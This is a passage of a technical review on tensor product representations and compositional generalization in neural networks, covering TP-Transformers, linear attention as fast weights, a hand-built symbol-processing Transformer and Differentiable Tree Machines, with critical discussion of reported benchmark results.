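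Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary Transformer might resolve the ambiguity with additional heads or the nonlinear processing between attention layers, though they were unsure how cleanly. In their example, the pairing is missing only from the position that averaged the two vectors. The vector *a′* still contains *b* and not *d*, so a later layer that reads *a′* alone can recover the right denominator.

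### What the heads preserve

Additional heads help because each head writes its result through its own output matrix. Suppose one head retrieves the subject of "chase" and another retrieves its object, and that "cats" is represented by (1, 2) and "dogs" by (3, −1). If the first head's matrix writes to the first two entries of a four-number vector and the second's to the last two, "cats chase dogs" gives (1, 2, 3, −1) and "dogs chase cats" gives (3, −1, 1, 2). A later layer can then compute who is chasing whom from the vector alone.

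This can be written in a more general form. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the results of the heads and W₁, W₂ and so on are their output matrices, the layer adds up:

W₁v₁ + W₂v₂ + … = W(v₁ ⊗ h₁ + v₂ ⊗ h₂ + …)

Here h₁ is (1, 0, 0, …), h₂ is (0, 1, 0, …), and W consists of all the output matrices placed side by side. The right-hand side has the same form as the general TPR that McCoy and colleagues use, with the head's number as the role. So even an ordinary attention layer binds fillers to roles, and the claim that its graph disappears cannot be literally true of every Transformer.

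Still, this is a weak kind of binding. The number of roles is fixed at the number of heads, which was eight per layer in the models that Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues trained. A head may pass on information about subjects in one sentence and something else in the next, so it need not represent any one relation. If a head divides its attention among several tokens, later layers receive the mixture but not the weights that produced it. The output matrices may also write to overlapping parts of the vector, where the heads' outputs interfere with each other and with what was already there.

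A token's vector may have enough room to keep information about different relations separate. In their trained models, Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues could reconstruct nearly all of a token's 512-number vector from the 64-number value that a single head computed from it, which suggests that much of the vector's capacity was spare. But nothing in an ordinary Transformer's design makes training use that capacity to separate relations.

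Smolensky has also made a weaker criticism, that current systems lack a strong bias toward encoding the world compositionally. An inductive bias is the tendency that a network's design gives it before it sees any data, and it is distinct from what the network can represent. Showing that some setting of the weights would preserve the graph therefore refutes the stronger criticism but not the weaker one.

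### Linear attention

A simplified form of attention has an even closer connection to TPRs. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, start by leaving out the exponential and the division, so that each weight is just the match between a query and a key. The output for a query q is then:

Σ_i v_i (k_i · q) = (Σ_i v_i ⊗ k_i) q

The sum in brackets on the right is a TPR in which the values are the fillers and the keys are the roles. Multiplying it by the query is unbinding. If "lock" is the value with key L and "able" is the value with key R, the sum is the grid for [lock able] from the earlier example, and a query equal to L retrieves "lock". Practical versions of linear attention also apply a function to the keys and queries and usually keep the division, but they store the same kind of sum.

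The connection explains a weakness of linear attention. Ordinary attention stores every key and value separately, so its memory grows with the text, while linear attention adds them all to one grid of fixed size. Once the grid holds more keys than each key has entries, the retrieved values begin to mix, as fillers do in a TPR with too many roles. To reduce this interference, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber have the network retrieve the old value for a key before storing a new one, then replace some or all of the old value.

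The network learns all the vectors, whereas Smolensky's original TPRs in 1990 required the designer to know the structure in advance. However, this doesn't fully answer the objection about the disappearing graph. The grid stays inside its layer, where later tokens can use it, and the next layer receives only what the queries retrieved. The key also identifies the stored item, not its relation to the token that retrieves it. Most importantly, the exact equivalence holds only without the exponential, which ordinary Transformers keep.

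### A Transformer built to process symbols

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) shows how attention can encode structure in vectors that later layers use. Three of the five researchers behind the 2022 proposal worked on the paper with several colleagues. They set every weight of a modified Transformer by hand. The model performs a kind of in-context learning, in which it learns a task from an example in its input without any change to its weights.

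In one task, the example shows that B C V D E becomes D E V B C. Given F G V J K L, the network must produce J K L V F G. The letters are deliberately meaningless, so knowledge of English cannot help. The network has to find the rule that whatever comes before the V swaps places with whatever comes after it.

The network first labels the parts of its input. V appears in both the example and the new string, so the network marks it as a separator. B C and D E both reappear in the example's answer, so they must be the contents of two slots. Their order there shows that the answer begins with the second slot. In the new string, F G is likewise in the first slot and J K L is in the second. The network then writes the answer one symbol at a time. It copies J because J starts the second slot, continues with K and L until the slot ends, and then writes V and the contents of the first slot.

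Each token's vector consists of separate registers for its symbol, position, slot and other properties. The researchers' simulator has 41 registers of 96 numbers each by default, and each register stores a value by setting one of its numbers to 1 and the rest to 0. The whole vector is a TPR, with the registers as roles and their contents as fillers. Each layer carries out one rule, such as marking a symbol as a separator if it appears in both strings. The layer tests the rule's condition by matching a query to a key, and the value supplies the new contents of a register. Later layers can then read the slot labels that earlier layers wrote, an ability that was missing according to the 2022 objection.

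The network got every answer right on the first 1,000 examples from each of four test sets. Three of the sets were deliberately unlike the data used to train ordinary networks, which had performed poorly on those sets. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues also proved that networks of this type can carry out any computation that a conventional computer can, given enough steps and memory.

But the network differs from an ordinary Transformer in several ways. Its attention selects exactly one token instead of blending several, and a special step ensures that each register holds only one value. It can repeat a group of layers until nothing changes. It also passes its full internal state from one output position to the next, whereas a standard Transformer passes on only the symbol it has just produced. In the journal version's appendices, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) describe these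 last two features as additions to the basic architecture.

The network is also less flexible than its perfect scores suggest. Each symbol in a question or answer can belong to only one slot or separator. So to handle a rule for dividing fractions, the researchers had to write the parentheses and division signs in several different ways, so that no sign appeared twice in the same string. Because the network's registers contain only whole values, Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly call it an implementation of a symbolic machine.

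### Does this revise the diagnosis?

The construction substantially weakens the strong objection. In 2022, Smolensky and colleagues wrote that recent AI used only "limited" forms of neurocompositional computing, but in 2024, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues suspected that Transformers succeed because they satisfy both principles. Their network shows how attention could record abstract structure in a token's vector, although only in a modified architecture.

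They wrote that the best networks still often fail dramatically on new combinations, and suggested training standard Transformers to favor attention to a single source and registers with a single value. That proposal fits the softer criticism because it would give networks a stronger bias toward structure they can already represent. They also stressed that they had shown what a Transformer can compute, not what it can learn.

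*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs? (2025)* studies a Transformer that learned to trace variables through short synthetic programs. For example, if a program sets *a* to 7 and then sets *b* equal to *a*, the value of *b* is 7. The network had no built-in mechanism for variables, but interventions on its internal states showed that it had learned to use its vectors as a memory with addresses. Specialized heads moved information about the assignments between tokens. The task is narrow, but the result shows that training alone can produce such a mechanism.

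Raphaël Millière goes further in the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University. He proposes that attention gives Transformers a "fuzzy" form of variable binding, and that this largely explains the performance of language models. If he is right, the blending that Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues removed from their network may be part of why ordinary Transformers work.

### Three meanings of "compositional"

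Part of the disagreement arises because "compositional" is used in three senses. Architectural compositionality is structure in a network's design, such as the grid of a convolutional network or the graph of an attention layer. Representational compositionality is structure in the vectors the network learns. Behavioral compositionality is success on new combinations of familiar parts.

A network can have one of these without the others. Training may not make role vectors different, even if the design provides separate ones. A network's vectors may contain well-separated parts that its later layers don't use, like the program that stored "unlockable" as a tree but looked up its meaning in a table. Goodale and Mascarenhas's list of four sentences produces perfect behavior on those sentences without representing their parts.

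According to the 2022 diagnosis, both kinds of network have some architectural compositionality, though convolutional networks have only the spatial kind. On this account, Transformers lack representational compositionality because no vector encodes the graph for later layers, and this lack explains their failures in behavior. Whether a particular trained Transformer lacks representational compositionality depends on its vectors, and McCoy and colleagues have since found close approximations to TPRs in several standard networks.

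The milder criticism is that the architecture does too little to push a network toward compositional vectors. This could be true even if every large language model had such vectors, because enough training data can make up for a weak bias.

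## Do networks with built-in structure generalize better?

If ordinary Transformers have too weak a bias toward compositional vectors, networks with explicit fillers and roles should generalize better. Researchers built several such networks between 2018 and 2022, and Smolensky and colleagues present them as the second generation of neurocompositional computing. Most beat the ordinary networks they were tested against. But the largest margins came from designs tailored to one kind of task, and in the tests that held network size constant, the gains were usually about a point or less.

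### Inside a TP-Transformer layer

The most general of these designs is the TP-Transformer, which Schlag and colleagues introduced in 2019. Their main version had six layers, each of which works as follows:

1. Each head multiplies a token's vector by four learned matrices instead of the usual three. The results are a query, a key, a value and a role vector, with 64 numbers each.
2. The head compares queries with keys in the ordinary way and computes a weighted average of the values for each token. This average is the filler.
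3. The head binds the filler to the receiving token's role vector by multiplying the two number by number.
4. Each head's result passes through its own output matrix. The layer adds up the results and adds the total to the token's existing vector.

In the third step, the head computes only the 64 diagonal cells of the tensor product grid, because the full grid for a 64-number filler and a 64-number role would have 4,096 cells and require too much computation. In the earlier example, the grid for [lock able] had the rows (3.0, −1.0) and (0.4, 2.2), so its diagonal is (3.0, 2.2), while the diagonal for [able lock] is (2.6, −2.0). The two orders still have different diagonals, but exact unbinding is no longer possible because two numbers cannot determine the four numbers in the two fillers. Schlag and colleagues argued that training can adjust the matrices so that the diagonal preserves as much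 of the grid as any 64 numbers could.

Later layers therefore receive information with a flexible label on it. A plain Transformer labels it only by head, but here one head can use different roles for different tokens. This resolves the ambiguity between (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b). If ⊙ stands for multiplication number by number, the position that averages *a′* and *c′* now receives a vector containing:

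Mb ⊙ r_a + Md ⊙ r_c

In the other expression, *b* and *d* swap places. The two sums generally differ if the roles r_a and r_c differ, so a later layer can recover which denominator belonged to which numerator.

However, the design doesn't force the roles to differ. The layer computes each role from the receiving token's vector, not from the attention weights, so it still discards its table of weights. Training has to turn the role vectors into names for relations, and in the math model it partly did. Schlag and colleagues grouped the role vectors from one head and found separate groups for digits in numerators and denominators. In a fraction such as (a/b)/(c/d), which equals ad/bc, the head treated *d* as part of a numerator, so the role reflected what *d* does in the calculation even though it is written as a denominator.

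### Copying five digits

In the simplest test of whether built-in structure helps, reported in the 2022 article, Smolensky and colleagues trained networks to read five digits and write them out again. They withheld from training every sequence in which any digit matched its position, such as a 1 in first position or a 2 in second. For example, they excluded 3, 9, 7, 4, 7 because its fourth digit is 4. Training still included 4s in other positions and other digits in fourth position, so a network that handled digits and positions separately could copy this sequence correctly. If the digits ran from 0 to 9, the rule excluded 40,951 of the 100,000 possible sequences.

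Smolensky and colleagues compared three designs: a Transformer, a TP-Transformer, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time and has little compositional structure built in. They trained 100 networks of each design and counted how many could copy every possible sequence. None of the LSTMs could, but about a third of the Transformers and over two thirds of the TP-Transformers could. The LSTMs often swapped neighboring digits into a more familiar order, turning 3, 9, 7, 4, 7 into 3, 9, 4, 7, 7. All three designs eventually reached 100 percent on sequences that followed the training pattern, but the TP-Transformer needed only about a tenth as many examples.

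A rough calculation shows how much of the gap between the two Transformers could be luck. Taking the counts as 33 and 67 out of 100, the difference is 34 percentage points, with a standard error of:

√(0.33 × 0.67/100 + 0.67 × 0.33/100) ≈ 0.066

The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 21 to 47 points. Chance differences between training runs are therefore very unlikely to explain the result. But the interval applies only to these networks on this task. The article doesn't give the networks' sizes, so it leaves open whether a larger or better-tuned Transformer would have closed the gap.

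Counting only perfect scores as successes also treats a network that miscopies one sequence in 100,000 the same as one that miscopies half of them. Smolensky and colleagues also measured accuracy on sequences with increasing numbers of digits in withheld positions. The LSTMs became steadily worse, but both kinds of Transformer lost little accuracy. The plain Transformer could evidently already handle most new combinations of digit and position, and the role vectors mainly made a training run more likely to end with no errors. This improved reliability, but by less than the counts of perfect networks suggest.

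### Stories with unfamiliar names

*Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (Schlag and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an earlier network that had to generalize in a similar way about people in stories. It was tested on bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks that each require reading a short story and answering a question with one word. The network stores each fact as the tensor product of three vectors. "Mary went to the kitchen" becomes Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ kitchen, which is a cube of numbers instead of a grid. The network's memory is the sum of these cubes. To answer "Where is Mary?", the network unbinds the memory with the vectors for Mary and is-at, which returns something close to the vector for "kitchen".

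If Mary then goes to the office, the network retrieves her old location, subtracts the old fact and adds the new one. A second operation can keep the old location under a different relation. A third stores a link in the opposite direction, so the network can also look up Mary given the kitchen. The network learned all the vectors in training, but Schlag and Schmidhuber chose the three operations.

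When trained on all 20 tasks together, the network had an average error rate of 1.3 percent over ten runs. The best earlier system in the comparison, the sparse differentiable neural computer, which is a network with a separate memory, averaged 6.4 percent.

To test generalization, Schlag and Schmidhuber took eight tasks that shared the same four characters and added five new names. Training included stories about Alex from all eight tasks, but Glenn appeared in six, Jordan in four, Mike in two and Logan in one. The test covered every name in every task, so seven of Logan's eight tasks were new for that name. Accuracy remained high on the new pairings of name and task. Smolensky and colleagues report that the network's lead over the previous best system was larger for names that appeared in fewer training tasks. This is what one would expect if the network had learned to separate people from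 what they do.

It is less clear how much of the success is due to TPRs in general. With only the first of its three operations, the network had an error rate above 5 percent on eight of the 20 tasks. Adding the reverse links reduced that number to one. The choice of operations therefore accounted for much of the success on the harder tasks, and these operations suit stories about who is where and who has what. Schlag and Schmidhuber also cautioned that their network received whole sentences as input, which made the problem slightly easier than it was for a competing network that received one word at a time.

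The method of subtracting an old fact before adding a new one remained in use longer than the story network. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber used a version of it in their 2021 work on linear attention. Other work on TPRs continued, including *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation* (2024).

### Writing programs one command at a time

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations*, gave their network a different kind of help. It reads a problem in English and writes a program to solve it. Ordinary networks wrote such programs one symbol at a time, but this one produces a whole command at each step, such as (add, x, 5). It treats its internal state as if it were the following TPR:

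x ⊗ add ⊗ first + 5 ⊗ add ⊗ second

Each argument's role is itself a combination of an operation and a position. The network unbinds the positions first and then the operation, which leaves the two arguments. Nothing sets the state to this form in advance, so training has to produce it. Chen and colleagues proved that if the unbinding steps return the right arguments, the state must equal the required TPR plus a remainder that doesn't affect their output.

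On AlgoLisp, a collection of Lisp programming problems, the network wrote programs that passed every test on 84.0 percent of the problems, compared with 67.5 percent for an LSTM-based network. Giving the LSTM-based network only the first network's part for reading the problem raised its score to 72.3 percent, and giving it only the part for writing the program raised it to 75.3 percent, so both parts helped.

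But the strongest rival, SAPS, scored 83.8 percent. After Chen and colleagues removed faulty problems from the test, their system still led SAPS by only half a point. SAPS had no TPRs, but it did have a pretrained component for producing programs as trees. So the results support building in knowledge about the structure of programs, but they give little reason to prefer TPRs to other ways of doing so.

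The margin was also modest on MathQA, a set of about 37,000 math word problems. The network wrote exactly the right operations for 71.9 percent of the test problems, against 67.0 percent for an LSTM that Chen and colleagues had tuned extensively. When they ran the programs, about 56 percent of the network's and 54 percent of the LSTM's gave the right answer. Some of the errors came from the dataset, since about 30 percent of its own reference solutions failed to produce the listed answer.

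Smolensky and colleagues highlight that the network wrote Lisp programs of up to 55 commands perfectly. The 55-command program is a single example, which the LSTM network got wrong, so it doesn't show how often the other network succeeded at that length. Chen and colleagues planned to combine their design with large pretrained networks such as BERT. General-purpose language models now do this task instead, and write much longer programs one token at a time.

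### The math model at equal size

Schlag and colleagues tested the TP-Transformer on the Mathematics Dataset, which has 56 categories of problems in areas such as arithmetic, algebra and calculus. An answer counts as correct only if every character is right. One set of test problems resembles the training problems, while another goes beyond them, for instance with larger numbers or more terms. The role vectors require extra weights, so Schlag and colleagues also trained two smaller versions. Every network in the table trained for a million steps.

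| Network | Weights | Problems like those in training | Problems beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 44.2 million | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.9% | 54.7% |
| Slightly smaller TP-Transformer | 43.0 million | 80.5% | 52.0% |
| Much smaller TP-Transformer | 30.0 million | 79.0% | 54.7% |

The full TP-Transformer beat the plain Transformer on both test sets, but with 11 percent more weights. The fairest comparison is with the slightly smaller version, which scored 1.0 point higher than the plain Transformer on familiar kinds of problems and 1.2 points lower on problems beyond the training range, where compositional generalization should help most. But the smallest version beat the plain Transformer on these harder problems with a third fewer weights. With only one score for each network, differences of about a point may be due to chance.

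A follow-up, *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (Russin, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021), found that the plain Transformer had learned some compositional processing without the role vectors. Russin and colleagues examined trained copies of both networks that Schlag and colleagues had released. If a network works out the parts of an expression separately, its vector for a plus sign should reflect the sum at that point, so two plus signs with similar sums should have similar vectors. Across all the operations they tested, the correlation between distances among vectors and differences among partial results was 0.31 in both networks. The correlation with other partial results in the same problem was much weaker, at 0.12 for the TP-Transformer and 0.17 for the plain Transformer.

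One comparison in the same study could mislead because the models had unequal training. On problems of the form x + y × z, the released TP-Transformer was right 92 percent of the time and the plain Transformer 38 percent, but the TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million steps and the plain Transformer for 700,000. When the same expression was the numerator of a fraction, the plain Transformer did better despite its shorter training, answering 98.5 percent of problems correctly compared with 89.5 percent for the TP-Transformer.

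### From continuous roles to nearly discrete ones

In *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) tested the original TP-Transformer on summarizing documents from four collections, and it had the lowest scores on all of them. They then had each head mix its role vector from a learned dictionary of 50 vectors instead of computing it freely. They took this method from a 2018 question-answering network with partly interpretable roles.

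The revised network beat the plain Transformer on three of the four collections. Jiang and colleagues scored summaries partly by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words they share with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 100. The following scores come from the test that let each network consider several candidate summaries:

| Collection | Transformer | Original TP-Transformer | Revised TP-Transformer |
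|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news (XSum) | 34.5 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| WikiHow instructions | 35.9 | 30.1 | 36.7 |
| Scientific papers | 38.0 | 34.7 | 38.4 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 41.2 | 40.7 | 41.0 |

The largest gain was on the BBC articles, whose one-sentence summaries often combine facts from several places. The plain Transformer did slightly better on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries borrow more of their wording from the text. This pattern fits the idea that roles help a network combine information, but the revised network also had 6 percent more weights than the plain one. Smolensky and colleagues call its performance a new state of the art, but Jiang and colleagues compared it only with the two other networks they trained themselves.

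The revision also complicates the case for continuity. Each head put almost all its weight on a single dictionary entry more than 90 percent of the time, so the roles that worked were nearly discrete. Continuity still mattered for learning, and the fillers remained continuous. But blended roles like the one in the analysis of *petit ami* gave the network no obvious benefit, and the version with unrestricted continuous roles failed.

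### The translation test

The best-controlled comparison came a year later in *Structural Biases for Improving Transformers on Translation into Morphologically Rich Languages* (Soulos, Rao and colleagues, 2022), which tested translation from English into Turkish and Inuktitut, an Inuit language of eastern Canada. Both languages build long words from many parts. For example, "He said he wanted to go to the landing strip" is a single seven-part word in Inuktitut. A network that separates structure from content should more easily put a familiar suffix on a new stem.

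Soulos and colleagues enlarged the plain Transformer's queries, keys and values so that both networks had about 74.4 million weights. They also tried adding structure in a second way, by splitting the Turkish and Inuktitut words into their meaningful parts before training. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language and number of training pairs | Transformer | TP-Transformer | Transformer, split words | TP-Transformer, split words |
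|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, 1.3 million | 7.5 | 8.4 | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| Turkish, 4 million | 18.7 | 18.9 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| Turkish, 28.7 million | 21.0 | 21.3 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Inuktitut, 1.3 million | 14.5 | 15.4 | 17.3 | 18.6 |

The TP-Transformer did better in every row, usually by less than a point. Its advantage was larger with little data, and Soulos and colleagues concluded that structure makes training more efficient. On the smallest Turkish set, however, splitting the words with a language expert's tool added about nine points, while the architecture's role vectors added one. With more data, both advantages in Turkish mostly disappeared.

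The scores for 1.3 million pairs are averages of three training runs, but each network had only one run on the larger Turkish sets, so the small differences there are uncertain. Human judges found fewer word-order problems in the TP-Transformer's Turkish, but in most comparisons a Turkish-speaking linguist found no clear difference in how well the two networks preserved the English meaning.

### What the comparisons leave open

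Comparing networks of equal size does not show that the roles cause an improvement. Schlag and colleagues point out that their binding step resembles a gate, a common device that multiplies one vector by another to control how much of each number passes through. Gates can help a network for reasons unrelated to compositional structure. A better test would scramble the role vectors in a trained TP-Transformer, or swap the roles of two tokens, and check whether the network confuses their positions. The grouping of roles into numerators and denominators is suggestive, but it shows only that the roles contain information about position.

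The evidence also comes from networks that are very small by current standards. The largest TP-Transformer in these experiments, the translation model, has 74.4 million weights, and its longest training run took 15 days on eight graphics processors. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, had 175 billion weights, over 2,000 times as many. None of these studies trained a TP-Transformer at anything near the scale of current language models, so they cannot show whether its advantage would hold at that scale.

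The Turkish results suggest that the advantage would shrink with more data. But even a very large collection of text omits most possible combinations, and a role vector might still help with those. To settle the question, researchers would need to train large networks with equal training budgets and test them on combinations known to be absent from the data. Soulos, Smolensky and others instead moved on to the differentiable tree machines, which have built-in operations on whole structures as well as a way to store them.

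## Can a network learn to compute with structures, and not only store them?

Second-generation networks put fillers and roles into a TPR, but mostly rely on ordinary neural layers to process it. In 2022, Smolensky and colleagues named three shortcomings that a third generation would have to overcome.

One problem, mentioned earlier, is that nothing pushes a network to use the separation of fillers from roles. Smolensky and colleagues wanted to build in a bias toward using it, and the Differentiable Tree Machine of 2023 is the most direct attempt.

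Another is nesting. The mathematics allows [lock able] to sit inside [un [lock able]], but the neural operations for this were still in development in 2022. The tree machine has such operations, up to a depth its designers fix in advance.

The last of the roadmap's three parts, processing by optimization, has advanced least. In the linguistic theories that grew out of TPRs, a grammar is a set of constraints stored in the strengths of a network's connections, and the network settles on the expression that best satisfies them. The scoring of French pronunciations described earlier works this way. Smolensky and colleagues cite one initial step toward using this kind of processing in AI, a 2019 model in which the vectors for entities and relations adapt to the facts around them in a knowledge graph. The tree machines don't continue this work, since they carry out a sequence of steps instead of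 searching for the best overall state.

### Taking a tree apart with matrices

In *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) built their network around three operations from Lisp, a programming language long used in symbolic AI. The operation *car* returns the left part of a tree, *cdr* returns the right part, and *cons* joins two trees under a new top node.

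Every position in the tree has its own role vector, named after the path that leads to it from the top. If 0 means left and 1 means right, the encoding of [un [lock able]] is:

T = un ⊗ r₀ + lock ⊗ r₁₀ + able ⊗ r₁₁

The role vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. To take the right part of the tree, the network has to delete "un" and move the other two words up one level, so r₁₀ must become r₀ and r₁₁ must become r₁. A single matrix does all of this:

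D₁ = Σ_x r_x r₁ₓᵀ

The sum covers every path x, including the empty path, which leads to the top. Each term works like unbinding: multiplying by r₁ₓᵀ gives 1 if the role is r₁ₓ and 0 if it is any other, so the term replaces r₁ₓ with r_x and removes everything else. A matching matrix, D₀, takes the left part. Two operations are then enough to extract "lock":

| Position | Original tree | After *cdr* | After *car* |
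|---|---|---|---|
| Top | – | – | lock |
| Left | un | lock | – |
| Right | – | able | – |
| Right, then left | lock | – | – |
| Right, then right | able | – | – |

The matrices change only the roles, so the vector for "lock" stays the same. The same matrices would work for any other words or larger structures in the same places, as long as the tree stays within the maximum depth. *Cons* works in the opposite direction. It moves one tree down to the left and another down to the right, adds them together, and can put a new label at the top.

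Researchers already knew that such matrices exist. Smolensky proved in 2012 that when inputs and outputs are TPRs, networks can compute many functions of this kind exactly. But a person had to work out which function was needed, whereas the tree machine learns a sequence of operations from examples of input and output trees.

### Learning the order of the steps

The tree machine's memory starts with only the input tree. At each step, a Transformer layer reads a compressed vector for every tree in memory. It then gives the three operations weights that add up to 1, and sets other weights that determine which stored trees each operation receives. The machine performs all three operations, adds the results in proportion to their weights and stores the blended tree in memory. After a preset number of steps, the machine outputs the latest tree.

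Blending makes it possible to learn the steps by small corrections. Suppose the machine should extract "lock" from [un [lock able]] in two steps, and leave *cons* out of account. In the first step, an untrained machine might give *cdr* a weight of 0.6 and *car* a weight of 0.4. The blended tree then contains [lock able] at strength 0.6, with "un" at the top at strength 0.4. In the second step, it might apply *car* with a weight of 0.7 and *cdr* with a weight of 0.3. "Un" disappears because there is nothing beneath it, and the top of the final tree holds:

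0.42 lock + 0.18 able

Raising the weight of *cdr* in the first step to 0.7 would change the answer to 0.49 lock + 0.21 able. Raising the weight of *car* in the second step to 0.8 would instead give 0.48 lock + 0.12 able. Both changes bring the answer closer to "lock", and the training algorithm can calculate how much each one helps. If the machine had to use a single operation at each step, slightly raising the weight of the right one would usually leave a wrong answer unchanged.

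### Results on new words and deeper trees

Soulos, Hu and colleagues tested the machine on four tasks, with 10,000 training examples for each. In three of them, the machine converts sentences from one grammatical form to another. For example, the tree for "some crocodile washed our happy thin donkey" becomes a logical form, with "washed" first and the two noun phrases after it as its arguments. In the fourth task, the label at the top of a sentence tree is a code for a sequence of one to four *car* and *cdr* operations, which the network has to carry out. There are 30 codes, and the network receives each one as a single symbol with no visible parts.

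One test used adjectives that never occurred in training. Another used sentences with three or four adjectives, although training sentences had at most two. Each extra adjective in a noun phrase made that part of the tree one level deeper. The comparison networks were a Transformer, an LSTM and a tree-based version of each. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, with a range where the comparison networks differed.

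| Task | Tree machine, new words | Other networks, new words | Tree machine, deeper trees | Other networks, deeper trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active to logical and back | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Passive to logical and back | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00–0.19 |
| Active or passive to logical | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Lisp sequences | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.47–0.74 |

According to the abstract, the comparison networks scored below 30 percent, which is true of the three language tasks but not of the Lisp sequences. All the networks scored almost perfectly on new examples of the kinds they had trained on, except the tree machine on the Lisp task, where it reached only 95 percent.

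The other networks' scores of zero on new words are weaker evidence against them than they seem. An ordinary network learns when to produce each word in its vocabulary, so it can't learn to produce an adjective that is missing from its training data. The tree machine doesn't need to recognize the adjective, because it moves the adjective's vector along with the rest of the tree. In effect, its designers gave it the ability to copy, so a comparison with a Transformer that has a copying mechanism would have been more informative. On the Lisp task, the other networks probably reached 0.66 because many of the correct answers leave out the new adjective.

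The averages also leave out training runs in which the tree machine failed to reach 90 percent accuracy on its training data. This doesn't invalidate the scores, because anyone using the machine could also detect and discard such runs, but the scores don't show how reliably the machine learns. Researchers at IBM and their colleagues later repeated the four tests with an improved version of the code and got similar scores, 0.96 or higher on every test. Their paper, *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (Thomm, Hersche and colleagues, 2024), still describes the training as unstable and applies the same 90 percent cutoff.

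The machine added new words to a tree in a way its designers had not expected. A passive sentence needs the words "was" and "by", which its logical form doesn't contain, and none of the three operations seems able to add a word in a position with nothing below it. The machine applied *cdr* to a tree with only one branch, which produced an empty tree, and then used *cons* to join two empty trees under the new word.

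### Better processing or better storage?

The tree machine differs from the second-generation networks in both its encodings and its operations, so its scores alone aren't enough to tell which difference matters. Soulos, Hu and colleagues separated the two by keeping the TPRs and letting the network learn the matrices for *car*, *cdr* and *cons* instead of fixing them in advance. On the conversion between active sentences and logical forms, accuracy with new adjectives stayed at 0.99, but accuracy on deeper trees fell from 1.00 to 0.35.

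A likely reason is that the deepest positions were always empty during training, so the network had no evidence about where to move a word from those positions, even if it had learned the right rule for every position above them. The fixed matrices, by contrast, apply the same rule at every depth. This is the best evidence for the roadmap's claim that a network can have well-separated roles and still fail to generalize if its processing doesn't exploit them.

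*Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026), which comes from outside the TPR tradition, supports the same conclusion. It studies a network that carries out logical deductions in several differentiable steps. To generalize to new combinations, the network had to connect its symbols correctly to what they stand for, but it also had to be trained to reason.

### A tree in reverse

Thomm and colleagues argue that the tree machine's high scores reflect invariance more than generalization, because the tests never required it to combine its operations in a new way. To convert an active sentence to logical form, the machine needs the same operations in the same order however many adjectives the sentence contains. It can identify the form of its input from the top part of the tree, and the tests change only the parts near the bottom. In the Lisp task, the code at the top determines the operations, and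 the tests don't change the codes.

They therefore devised a task in which a larger tree requires more operations. The machine has to reverse a sentence tree by swapping the two branches at every fork. Each swap requires extracting both branches and rejoining them in the opposite order, so an extra adjective adds operations.

With 28 steps, the original design reversed only 23 percent of familiar kinds of trees on average. Thomm and colleagues also tested a modified design, Differentiable Tree Experts. The original has a separate Transformer layer for every step, so it grows with the number of steps. The modified version uses the same 16 layers, called experts, at every step and mixes their decisions. With 56 steps, it reversed every familiar kind of tree correctly, including trees with new adjectives, and it had 27 million weights compared with the original's 47 million. Both designs scored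 zero on trees with additional adjectives. The 56-step figures come from a single training run each, but every version they tried with 28 steps also scored zero on these trees.

Invariance alone should not count against the machine. A person who turns a long sentence into the passive also moves the noun phrases without examining every adjective in them, and handling a part without regard to its contents is a large part of the purpose of compositional structure. But this ability is not enough for reversal, even though the rule is short: reverse both branches, then swap them. To apply it, a system has to call the same procedure again on each branch, however many levels there are. The tree machine has no procedures to call, so it has to list every operation in sequence, and a larger tree needs a list that did not appear in training. Even the modified design uses the current step number to choose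 its experts, which makes it easy to learn a fixed schedule.

The machine therefore has compositional data but not compositional control. An ordinary Transformer layer uses compressed summaries of the trees to choose the operations, and nothing in its design favors building new sequences of steps from familiar shorter ones. The hand-built 2024 network that filled in templates has a similar gap, and Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues list composition and recursion among its future extensions.

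### What continuity contributed

By the end of training, the tree machine had learned to put almost all its weight on one operation and one stored tree at each step instead of blending several, although the training objective did not reward this. So Soulos, Hu and colleagues could read its calculation as a program and follow a sentence through it step by step.

Blending was nevertheless essential during training. When the network had to choose single operations or single trees instead, using a standard method for learning discrete choices, it failed almost completely. Accuracy was zero whenever the choice of operation was discrete. When only the choice of trees was discrete, training accuracy averaged 8.6 percent with a standard deviation of 17.2 points, which is what five runs would produce if one reached 43 percent and the other four reached zero.

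Continuity helped the machine find a program, but the finished program barely used it. The summarization network described earlier also ended up with nearly discrete roles. Engineers have good reason to want continuity even if it only makes learning possible. The 2022 proposal makes the stronger claim that the encodings of a mature mind are continuous as well as compositional, but the tree machine's encodings after training are close to ordinary symbol structures.

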